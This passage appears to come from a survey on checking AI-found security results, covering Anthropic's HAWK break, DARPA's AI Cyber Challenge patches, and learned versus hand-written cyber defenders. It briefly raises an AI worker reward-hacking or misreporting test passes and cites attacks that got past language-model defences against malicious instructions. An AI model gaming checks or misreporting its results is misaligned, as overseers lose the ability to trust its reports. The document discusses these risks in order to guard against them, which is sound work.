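
Even at the upper limit, attacking HAWK-512 takes about 4.4 trillion times less work than before. In bits, that limit is still well above half the original figure, partly because it allows for nearly 4 million uses of the short-vector solver, while the designers' figure of 2¹⁵⁰ allows for only 512. The heuristic estimate follows the designers' method more closely and is near half.

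Both versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. Anthropic published the attack on July 28, 2026. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day, because the simple repairs would make it uncompetitive.

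### How people checked the attack

HAWK's designers had published a small version, HAWK-256, as a target for attackers. Anthropic estimates that breaking it takes 2³⁸ operations instead of 2⁶⁴, which is few enough to try. Straznickas and Weis attacked two public keys made with the official key generator and recovered each secret key in a few hours on a 96-core server. They then signed messages with the recovered keys, and HAWK's reference software accepted the signatures. A sceptic can generate a new key pair and repeat the test with the published code, giving it only the public key.

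The forged signatures show that the attack works on HAWK-256. For the larger versions, the estimates of the computation needed rest on a proof and a model, which experts had to check by reading. Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and their agreement is strong evidence because they had good reason to look for a mistake.

Mythos Preview's other main result was much harder to check. The model made the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack still needs about 2¹⁰⁵ messages encrypted under one key, so nobody can run it. The researchers ran a complete attack on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, timed parts of the real attack and calculated the rest. The model took about a week to develop the attack, and two people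 then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

People also make mistakes in attacks that they haven't run. In June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, described a far stronger attack, whose running time would grow only slowly with the size of the key. It relied on four unproven assumptions, and they made clear that they weren't claiming to have broken HAWK. Within days, they acknowledged that they had miscounted some of the mathematical objects involved and that the attack was much slower than they had thought. A forged signature would have settled whether the attack worked without anyone having to find the error.

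### Finding and repairing flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

A crashing input proves that a program has a flaw, but a repair is supposed to stop every input that could exploit that flaw. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested both finding and repairing flaws. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching real open-source software for flaws the organisers had planted and writing patches for them. People weren't allowed to help.

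DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. A later analysis, Zhang, Park and colleagues' *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2026), counts 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

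The organisers could check a discovery by running the program on the input. They first tested each patch automatically to confirm that the program still worked and that none of the teams' crashing inputs still crashed it. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that they also inspected the patches by hand after the competition. This second check made a large difference. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's own account, reports that its system submitted plausible patches for 42 flaws and that the organisers accepted 31 of them.

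Zhang, Park and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI repair agents, and two experts reviewed the results. Of Claude Code's 53 patches, 20 passed every automatic test but were wrong, as were 26 of the other agent's 57. Some of the errors were:

- limiting how many times a loop could run, instead of fixing the fault that made it run forever
- closing one route to a flaw and leaving others open
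- stopping a crash in an image library but producing the wrong colours at the edges of pictures
- removing a line that released memory, so that the program gradually used more and more of it

Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model use, and reviewing them took a person-week. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models probably write better patches.

### Patches that pass the test

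Suppose a program has room for a 16-letter name, and a 20-letter name makes it crash. One patch rejects names of exactly 20 letters. Another rejects every name longer than 8 letters. Both stop the known crash and pass the ordinary tests if those use only short names. But an attacker can get past the first patch with a 21-letter name, and the second patch locks out many legitimate users.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass the usual tests, which replay the known attack and check the program's documented behaviour, while an attacker can still reach the flaw by another route. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an earlier study in which patches by novice programmers also passed the tests the programmers had been given but failed independent ones.

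Two studies from October 2026 tested patches with new attacks instead of only replaying the original one. *P2Patch* (2026) covers 101 real vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. In 41 percent of runs, its attacker found a way past patches that had already been accepted. The system then added each successful attack to the list of attacks the next patch had to stop. This raised its score on held-back tests from 0.781 to 0.847 on one measure and from 0.421 to 0.625 on another. The improvement is useful, but the second score shows that many attacks still got through.

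*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested models in five software environments that had never been public, so the models couldn't have seen the answers in training. After a defender had stopped the first attack, another one succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18 percent. The intervals weren't independent, so this isn't the share of patches that fail. The models' repair scores were higher than their attack scores in two environments and lower in three. Repairing a flaw is therefore not always harder than exploiting one, but it is harder to check that a repair has worked than that an attack has.

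Stronger tests seem to help. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the reviewers accepted every patch from the team Shellphish, whose system ran each patched program on many unusual inputs for five minutes before submitting the patch. Zhang, Park and colleagues caution that the flaws Shellphish patched may also have been easier.

### What a check can miss

A check can also reject a correct answer. One planted flaw in the AI Cyber Challenge crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some teams' systems ran it once, got no crash and discarded a valid discovery. Another flaw could not be detected by the most common sanitizer and needed a different one.

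The main danger with a formal proof is that the theorem doesn't express what people meant. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) warns that even when Lean accepts a proof, an expert often has to check the wording of the theorem. Suppose a theorem states that nobody can misuse a signature made with a properly generated key. Lean can confirm the proof, but the theorem doesn't cover keys that an attacker has maliciously constructed.

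HAWK had a problem of this kind before Anthropic's attack. Its specification claimed several security properties beyond resistance to forgery, citing a published analysis. Some of these are supposed to hold even when an attacker chooses the public key. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, showed that the claim was false because HAWK's reference software barely checked whether public keys were valid. A proof checker wouldn't have caught this if the theorem had assumed honestly generated keys.

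The system under test may also be able to influence the check. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes an AI system that tests its patches in three stages. The attack must work on the original program, fail after the patch, and work again once the patch is removed. The last stage shows that the patch, and not some other change, stopped the attack. All 23 patches passed. But the AI worker recorded the results by transcribing what the program printed, and the researchers did not rerun the tests. An agent that made a copying error or engaged in reward hacking could have reported a pass that never happened.

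Anyone relying on a check should run it on a separate machine that the system can't change, and keep some tests hidden from the system. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* also recommends keeping the result of every individual test, so that a skipped test doesn't look like a pass. The HAWK attack is easy to trust partly because HAWK's designers had written the verification software themselves.

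### Which learned defences can be checked

A learned attacker often produces a record that others can check. Anyone can replay the games in which an adversary beat KataGo, and an attack on a simulated network is a list of actions. A defender's record shows only that it survived one attacker.

Some learned defences do leave something to check. In a small game, a complete strategy can be written down and its exploitability calculated exactly, as Li and Huang did, without trusting the training that produced it. A learning system can also write rules for a simpler device, such as a firewall, which decides which connections a network allows. Suppose the laptop in the office network must never connect to the factory server, and a learned system proposes three rules, of which the firewall applies the first that fits:

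1. Allow any connection on port 443, the channel for encrypted web traffic.
2. Block all connections from the laptop to the factory server.
3. Allow everything else.

The second rule seems to meet the requirement, but the first rule applies before it, so the laptop can still reach the factory server on port 443. A program can find this error by trying all 65,536 ports. If the first two rules are swapped, the same program shows that every port is closed. A larger network has too many combinations of addresses and ports to try, but each rule covers a simple range, so a checker can compare whole ranges at once. It can check every change the system proposes before the firewall installs it.

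This check covers only direct connections. An intruder on the laptop could take over the file server and connect to the factory server from there, so the requirement should also cover indirect routes. The check also doesn't show whether the staff can still do their work. Testing that needs a second requirement that lists the connections that must stay open.

A detection rule is another product that people can examine by itself. A learned system might propose raising an alarm whenever a machine contacts more than 100 others in a minute. An analyst can run this rule on last month's records and count the false alarms. The analyst can also see that an attacker could avoid the alarm by contacting no more than 100 machines a minute. But the analyst can't tell from the rule how many real attackers would be that careful, and would have to estimate this from past intrusions or test it with a trained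 attacker.

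## Finding out why the strategy works

An analyst can read a detection rule to see why it raised an alarm, but nobody can read a neural network this way, so an investigator has to work out indirectly why its strategy succeeds. The easiest methods need only recordings of the network's play, and the hardest involve looking for ideas stored inside it.

### Replaying episodes and changing one thing

Claypoole and colleagues replayed the standard CAGE 2 evaluation and recorded the true state of every machine before each of the defender's actions. When the attacker and the defender acted on different machines in the same step, the researchers could tell exactly what each action had done. The winner, CardiffUni, relied on inspecting machines and removing intruders, while Mindrake, which came third, relied on decoys. Both usually cleared an intruder within a step or two.

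The recordings also help explain CardiffUni's many useless Remove actions. It usually chose Remove when it had no break-in to respond to, and the competition's scoring doesn't penalise that action. These actions were harmless in the simulator, but on a real network they might shut down programs that people were using.

Analysts can also infer a false cause from recordings. Decoys seemed to block up to 94 percent of the break-ins that would have immediately given the attacker full control of a machine. But when Mindrake was defending, most attacks on user machines met no decoys, while every attack on enterprise servers met at least one. Comparing attacks with and without decoys therefore partly compares user machines with servers. Running the same episodes with the decoys switched off would be a better test. Wang and colleagues did this kind of experiment in Go when they changed the colour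 of one stone to break a ring.

### Scoring which inputs mattered

In an ablation, the investigator hides one kind of input from the policy and measures how far the score falls. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with defenders for CAGE 2 in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*. A defender trained against the attacker Meander normally scored −17.71. Its score fell to −44.70 when the researchers hid which machines Meander had scanned, and to −781.23 when they hid which machines Meander had broken into.

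They also used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. In principle, it adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output. Suppose a policy restores the file server if either of two sensors reports a break-in, and both do. Hiding one sensor changes nothing, so ablation gives each an importance of zero. SHAP gives each a half, because each is added first in half of the orders and only the first one added triggers the restoration.

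The two methods can therefore give different results without either being wrong. For one of the defenders trained against B-line, hiding the scans seemed to hurt performance most, while SHAP ranked the break-ins as most important.

Foley and colleagues wanted to know whether their agents were defending the network or exploiting the scoring. They found that the break-in information was important to the agents' decisions, and conclude that the agents are aware of the need to remove attackers. But the result shows only that the policies use this information. A defender that had learned to restore machines just before the simulator counted them might use it just as much. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) add in *Unveiling the Black Box* that people can manipulate methods of this kind, which alter inputs, to produce misleading explanations.

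### Extracting a decision tree with VIPER

Policy extraction trains a readable model to imitate the network. The model is usually a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the file server's alarm is on. The simplest approach is to record what the network does and fit a tree to the recordings. But the tree will make some mistakes, and these can lead to situations the network never reached, so the recordings contain no examples of what to do next.

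Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this problem with an algorithm called VIPER:

1. Let the network play some episodes, and record each state together with the network's action.
2. Give each state a weight that reflects how costly a mistake there could be.
3. Draw a training set from the records, picking states in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
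4. Let the tree play, and record the states it reaches. Label each one with the action that the network would have taken there.
5. Add these examples to the records and go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in testing.

The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward the network expects if it plays as usual from that state, and Q(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a and then plays as usual. The minimum is over all possible actions, so the weight is the cost of the worst single mistake.

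In the office network with ten steps left and no further attacks coming, restoring the file server at once gives a total of −0.1 if its alarm is on. The worst mistake is to restore a clean machine first, which gives −3.2, so the weight is the difference, 3.1. If no alarm is on, doing nothing gives 1.0 and the worst mistake gives −0.1, so the weight is 1.1. A recorded state with the alarm on is therefore nearly three times as likely to enter the training set as one with no alarm on.

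The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On a version of the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) that played perfectly. A similar method without the weighting needed 7,967. Even 769 nodes are a lot to read, and a tree that controlled a simulated running robot had 9,757.

Bastani and colleagues also extracted a 31-node tree for a simpler game in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in testing, as the original network had. But a solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The network didn't fail in that case, although the researchers couldn't rule out other failures. They used the counterexample to find the bad decision in the tree and added one node to correct it. The solver then proved in under five seconds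 that the repaired tree never loses.

An organisation can install the tree in place of the network, so that differences between the two no longer matter. If it keeps the network, the tree is only a guess about how the network works. A tree that agrees with the network in 99 percent of states may summarise it well, but an attacker will look for weaknesses in the other 1 percent.

Some policies can't be approximated well by a tree, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that trees extracted from them perform poorly. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a simple attempt to extract a tree from a defender based on a graph network, which can apply the same policy to different computer networks. The tree took its inputs from specific machines, so it couldn't fully represent that general policy. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to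 several agents, which a team of defenders like the one in CAGE 4 would need.

### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

A tree gives one action at a time, but a chess strategy often depends on a plan that takes many moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports close matches for many human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network, although the network was trained without human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that people didn't already have.

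For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. A concept vector is a list of weights for these numbers, and the weighted sum measures how strongly the concept is present. To find a vector, the researchers compared two lines of play, the one AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse one. They required the vector to give the preferred line a higher sum at every step, or a lower sum if the plan was to avoid something.

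Suppose a layer has three activations, which are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 in the preferred line and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 in the worse one. Many sets of weights would separate the two lines. The method picks the set with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero. Here it would use only the first activation. The researchers also added worse lines that branched off later to narrow the choice further.

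They then filtered the vectors in two ways. One filter tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same early version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

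To test whether a concept was new, the researchers tried to rebuild its vector from patterns of activations in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original ones. Passing this test shows that a concept is unusual in recorded human games, but a grandmaster might still know it and rarely play it.

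### The test with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested 13 of the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

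| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published change for the fourth grandmaster is 6 points, but the puzzle counts give 9. The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

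This is a small test, with four people and about a hundred answers. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the results were eight rises, three ties and two falls. With an average of 0.85, these imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across concepts, so the gain is less certain than the reported error suggests.

The experiment also had no control group. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster might simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think that players at this level are less likely to do so. They could have checked by giving other grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did when they tested the early version of the program.

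One of the puzzles shows how hard the concepts are to describe. The grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated to that square. The weakness made it possible to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it. If the gain is real, the grandmaster learned to use an idea that nobody can yet state precisely. The researchers say that it isn't immediately clear what the concept's examples have in common.

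### What people learned from Go programs

Go professionals have trained with superhuman programs for about ten years. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) compares professional games from 1980 to 2026 with games by Go programs. It cites earlier research that links exposure to AI in board games with better and more novel moves, but also with a narrower range of patterns.

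Researchers measured "strategic tension" in Go, or how strongly the fates of different parts of the board depend on each other. They placed extra stones at random and used KataGo to see which groups and contested areas were likely to change hands together. Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high. Professional games since 2016 are closer to those of the program Leela Zero than earlier games were.

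Random moves produce the most tension for most of the game, and among human players tension falls as skill rises, so higher tension doesn't mean better play. The study therefore shows that professional play has become more like a strong program's, but the evidence that it has improved comes from the earlier research on move quality. The change began eight years before AlphaGo, around the time weaker programs such as Crazy Stone appeared, so AlphaGo can't be the only cause. Professionals learned by practising with the programs and didn't need an explanation of how the networks work internally.

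### Explained network defenders

An explanation is faithful if it gives the policy's actual reasons for acting, not just plausible ones. The learned defender that won the first CAGE competition shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. It had one specialist policy for the B-line attacker, another for the Meander attacker, and a learned controller that chose between them at each step.

In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024, first presented in 2022), Foley, Highnam and colleagues credit the defender's success to its controller's skill at choosing the right specialist. The defender scored −8.43 on average, almost the same as the −8.41 of a version that always knew which attacker it faced. A version that chose specialists at random scored −37.6.

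Foley and colleagues later tested the controller in CAGE 2. Over 100 steps, it picked the specialist for the actual attacker only 30.3 percent of the time against B-line and 42.9 percent against Meander. The whole defender still scored −47.60 against Meander, much better than the −201.13 its B-line specialist scored alone. The controller may have picked the wrong specialist mainly when the choice made little difference. CAGE 2 is a different version of the task, so these results don't disprove the original explanation, but they show that a good score was weak evidence for it.

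Some newer defenders use explanations during training. *DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) describes one built for long, multi-stage intrusions. The defender receives a graph of programs, files and connections, and its explanations identify the parts of the graph, the earlier moments and the internal features that most influenced a decision. Training rewards the defender for relying on the evidence its explanations identify and for a high "explanation confidence" score.

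The defender stopped 89.6 percent of attacks, compared with 84.7 percent for the same design without explanations. No comparison system was trained with meaningless explanations, so part of the gain might come from the extra constraint on training. Phan and Bauschert report a fidelity of 0.79 and a confidence of 0.86, but the confidence score isn't an independent check, because training was designed to raise it. Two-fifths of the confidence score also depends on the share of the graph's total importance that the explanation includes, which is always at least 90 percent with this method.

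*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lets an explanation score influence whether the defender may carry out an action. It argues that explanations in cybersecurity usually come after the decision and have no effect on it. But letting the score influence actions rewards the policy for explanations that score well, whether or not they are true.

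Goel and colleagues instead explain how attackers learn. They tracked an attacker's estimates of each action's value throughout training in Microsoft's CyberBattleSim. They found that a common technique, which replays surprising experiences more often, could make learning worse in large networks in ways the overall score didn't show. Tracking these estimates is useful for debugging, but they have tested it only in simulation and not yet with security staff.

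There is little evidence that explanations of learned defenders help analysts make better decisions. *DeepFaith* (2026), a follow-up to *DeepXplain*, acknowledges that the earlier system's explanations don't directly help with communicating with analysts. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compares how analysts work with four styles of explanation, but the advice they received came from a fixed template rather than a learned defender.

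*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a stronger experiment, in which 167 security analysts each sorted 25 suspicious emails. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts together with brief reasons and information about its accuracy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdicts. Because the agent was right about every email, the trial also couldn't measure whether the reasons would help analysts notice a mistake or persuade them to accept it.

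### Whether an explanation makes a strategy reliable

A strategy can be easy to understand and easy to beat, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors. Foley and colleagues give a more practical example. They diagrammed the two attackers' behavior and saw that Meander, unlike B-line, scans two different machines within its first four steps. They turned this into a rule that identified both attackers perfectly and chose the specialist once, at the fourth step. With the same specialists, replacing the learned controller with this rule improved the score against Meander from −21.21 to −17.32.

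Anyone who reads the rule can see how to get around it. An attacker could behave like Meander but wait until the fifth step to scan a second machine, and would then face the B-line specialist for the rest of the episode. That specialist scored −269.64 against Meander. The attack is hypothetical, but it would require no training or access to a neural network.

A strategy can also be sound without an explanation of why it works. KataGo's later analysis supported AlphaGo's Move 37 without anyone having to explain the network that chose it. Calculating exactly how exploitable a strategy is in a small game doesn't require an explanation either.

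The opposing view, that people must understand a strategy to repair, audit or adapt it, is too strong, but understanding can help with repair. In the paddle game, the researchers could find the faulty decision in the tree, correct it with one node and prove that the correction worked. KataGo's developers couldn't do this. People understood the ring weakness only after an adversary had found it, and years of extra training examples haven't fully removed it. However, Potteiger and colleagues greatly improved KEEP's score against a learned attacker by retraining it, without explaining why it had failed. A repair made without an explanation needs to be tested against new attacks, as does one based on an explanation that may be wrong.

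An auditor who wants to know why a defender took the factory server offline has a stronger need for an explanation. A recording shows which alarms were on, but not which of them led to the decision. A false explanation could be worse than none, because the auditor might approve a policy whose decisions depend on something else.

*Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (2024) reports a 39 percent higher average reward than a leading CAGE 2 method against an attacker that switches strategy partway through. People can read the tree that decides when to change behaviour, although some of those behaviours are learned. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from readability, since an unreadable system might also learn when to switch.

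Knowing why a strategy works can at least tell an organisation when to retest it. If a defence works because attackers can't recognise its decoys, for example, the organisation should retest it whenever attackers find a new way to detect them. It can check that explanation beforehand by marking the decoys so that a simulated attacker can avoid them. If the defender's results hardly change, the decoys weren't the reason for its success.

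## Comparing learned strategies with human-designed defences

People who write a defence by hand can usually say why they expect it to work, which is hard to do for a neural network. Hicks and colleagues argue for learning because attackers often exploit assumptions that people made when they designed a system, and a reinforcement-learning agent doesn't start from those assumptions. But the agent does pick up the assumptions built into its simulator, so neither argument settles which kind of defence is better. A fair test would give both kinds the same information, actions and attacker, but few published experiments do.

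### Rules against learned policies in the CAGE challenges

The organisers of CAGE 2 supplied a learned defender and a rule-based one as baselines. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the learned defender did much better by every measure. But the rule-based defender was easy to beat because it could only restore machines, and each restoration carries a one-point penalty.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 16 of the competition's entries. Hierarchical learning, in which a selector chooses between several trained policies, did best as a class, and the leading entry combined it with a hand-written heuristic. The midpoints of that entry's scores against B-line and Meander add up to about −54.6. The total for the next entry, an ensemble that pooled many trained policies, is about −56.9, and it did better than the leader against B-line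 in the longer episodes. The gap is small and the two entries differ in many ways, so the heuristic may not be the reason for the lead.

In CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues wrote simple defenders as experimental controls. One inspects a machine after its first alert and restores it after the second, or as soon as it finds a malicious file. They paired this rule with a scripted supervisor that could see the true state of the network and occasionally ordered a restoration, then tested the pair against Wrecker, their hand-adjusted attacker. They gave KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two reference defenders, the same supervisor.

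| Defender, with the same supervisor | Orders sent at any time | Orders sent only to free agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written alert rule | −950 | −373 |
| KEEP | −663 | −491 |
| H-MARL Expert | −744 | −428 |

The columns differ because a Restore in CAGE 4 takes five steps. If an agent receives another order during those steps, the simulator discards the new order without an error message, but still deducts a point if that order was a Restore. KEEP and H-MARL Expert already wait until they are free, so for them only the supervisor's orders changed. The hand-written rule had also been losing its own orders this way, and it went from worst to best once it waited.

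This suggests that a simple rule can compete with the best learned defenders. It doesn't show that the rule is better, because the supervisor had information that no real defender has, and Rice and colleagues give no score for the rule alone. They also tested a rule that is always told which machines the attacker holds and restores them. It scored −275 against Wrecker without a supervisor, compared with −1,116 for KEEP and −843 for H-MARL Expert. That comparison is unfair, but it suggests that better monitoring might help a network more than a cleverer policy.

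### A hand-written coordinator against a learned one

The clearest comparison is in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), in which Singh, Rathbun and colleagues trained one specialist policy to investigate machines and another to recover them. In the version called H-MARL Expert, a hand-written rule chooses recovery if there is a clear sign of compromise, such as a malicious file, and investigation otherwise. In H-MARL Meta, a neural network learns to make this choice while the specialists stay fixed.

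| Attacker | Hand-written coordinator | Learned coordinator | Single learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −129.5 | −181.6 | −179.8 |
| Stealthy scanning | −99.5 | −184.8 | −165.8 |
| Fast, noisy scanning | −118.2 | −207.7 | −227.9 |
| Focused on the critical service | −173.2 | −278.8 | −247.2 |

The hand-written coordinator won against all four attackers. Against the standard attacker, 73 percent of its recoveries were on machines the attacker actually controlled, compared with 61 percent for the learned coordinator. The specialists had trained under the hand-written rule, which may have given it an advantage. Still, the rule is simple enough for a neural network to represent, so training failed to find a good strategy that was available.

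The result changed when Singh and colleagues added a third specialist that blocks traffic between parts of the network. Blocking also stops legitimate users, and the researchers had no clear way to decide when it was worthwhile. When there was no sign of compromise, their hand-written rule chose at random, investigating 75 percent of the time and controlling traffic the rest. Training became unstable with this rule, and the learned coordinator did better. A well-informed person might write a better rule, so the experiment mainly shows that hand-written coordination works when people know what should trigger each response.

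### Language-model defenders

A language model can defend a network without being trained on it, and can give a reason for each action. Rice and colleagues describe a comparison by Castro and others between language-model defenders and a retrained KEEP. The comparison covered five attackers but only two episodes. The released KEEP's score has a standard deviation of about 61 points between episodes, so an average over two would have a standard error of about 43 points, too large to rank most defenders.

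In about a fifth of its 499 recorded decisions in one episode, the model noted that a decoy was still being set up and ordered an inspection anyway. The simulator discards such orders, however fluently the model explains them. The researchers had left out the option of doing nothing so that the model would stay active.

### Worst cases, change and repair

None of these studies trained an attacker against a purely hand-written network defender, so we can't fairly compare worst-case losses. H-MARL Expert, which combines a hand-written coordinator with learned components, still lost heavily to both Wrecker and Trident, although it lost less than KEEP did.

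A rule based on alerts works on a network of any size, whereas many neural networks need a fixed list of machines. But the rule fails when monitoring misses attacks. Potteiger and colleagues added a stealthy break-in to CAGE 2 that monitoring detects only 10 percent of the time. If those detections were the only source of alerts, two such break-ins on the same machine would trigger a rule that requires two alerts just 1 percent of the time. A learned policy that relied on the same alerts would have the same problem.

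People can often repair a rule by changing a line or two, once they know what is wrong. Retraining can repair a learned policy without a diagnosis, but its results vary. Designs that combine learned and hand-written parts can be hard to repair automatically. Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP but left out CardiffUni, because its hand-written selector didn't fit their training method without substantial changes.

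### Patrols computed from a human-written model

People can also define the problem and have a computer find the strategy. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender commits to a patrol plan, and an attacker watches for long enough to learn the plan's probabilities before choosing a target. The attacker might know that a guard visits a fuel dock one day in four, but not whether today is one of those days. People list the targets and estimate what each outcome is worth to each side. A solver then finds the patrol probabilities that leave the defender best off once the attacker has responded.

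Suppose one guard protects a ferry terminal and a fuel dock. A successful attack costs the defender 9 points at the terminal and 3 at the dock, and an attack on a guarded target fails. If the guard is at the terminal with probability p, the average loss is

- 9(1 − p) if the attacker chooses the terminal
- 3p if the attacker chooses the dock

An attacker who wants to do the most damage will choose the site with the larger expected loss. The best plan makes the expected losses at the terminal and the dock equal by guarding the terminal with probability p = 0.75, which gives an average loss of 2.25. Guarding the terminal every day would raise the loss to 3, because the attacker would go to the dock, and dividing the time evenly would raise it to 4.5.

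If the planners instead believe that the attacker mainly wants to destroy fuel, and values success at 6 points at the dock and 2 at the terminal, the solver's answer reverses. The guard should now spend almost three-quarters of the time at the dock, with p just above 0.25. The attacker can then expect about 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 points from the dock and very slightly less from the terminal, so they attack the dock. The defender's average loss is about 3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

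The plan might alarm a harbour master because it leaves the more valuable target unguarded on most days, but it is the best available if the attacker has these preferences and acts on them. If the planners are wrong and the attacker goes to the terminal, the average loss is 6.75. The first plan limits that loss to 2.25 whatever the attacker wants, because it depends only on the defender's estimates of damage.

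In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. Officers could override the schedule, and the program warned them if their changes made it too predictable (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008, *Deployed ARMOR Protection*). The paper's evaluation compared ARMOR's schedules with uniformly random ones, using the same kind of game model that ARMOR used to produce its schedules, so it couldn't test whether the model described real attackers.

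The US Coast Guard has used a similar system in the port of Boston since April 2011. *PROTECT* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) compared patrols before and after the system's introduction. The earlier schedules, drawn up by people, had a clear peak on one day of the week and a dip on another, which an attacker could have used. A team playing attackers also judged the new patrols a better deterrent. This is useful evidence about predictability, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the patrols prevented. The system also assumes that attackers sometimes choose poor targets, so its plan is not designed purely for the worst case.

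### Human-designed defences that failed

Research on image classifiers shows that human-designed defences can do very badly against an attacker who studies them. The attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find these changes by following the gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the output.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven made the gradient useless, for example by adding random noise or a step that has no gradient, but pictures that fooled the classifier still existed. The researchers averaged over the noise, or replaced the step with a smooth approximation, and followed the gradient as usual. They completely broke six of these defences and partly broke the seventh. The other two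 had trained the classifier on attacked pictures.

Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 more published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The designers had tried to test these defences against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, but the attacks they used were too weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in defences for language models. They got past 12 defences against malicious instructions, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the original evaluations had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

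These studies don't give a failure rate for human-designed defences in general, partly because researchers often choose targets they think they can learn from. But they show that publication and expert review are weak evidence of robustness. Reviewers can find a missing experiment or a mistake in an argument, but reading a design doesn't replace a determined search for attacks. HAWK, for example, had passed two rounds of a public standards process before a language model found its weakness.

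Experts can also notice part of a fault but miss its consequences. In April 2024, CAGE 4's maintainers confirmed that the simulator ignores orders to busy agents. When Rice and colleagues searched the project's public records in October 2026, they found no report that the simulator still penalises the Restore orders it ignores.

### Learned choices inside human-written structures

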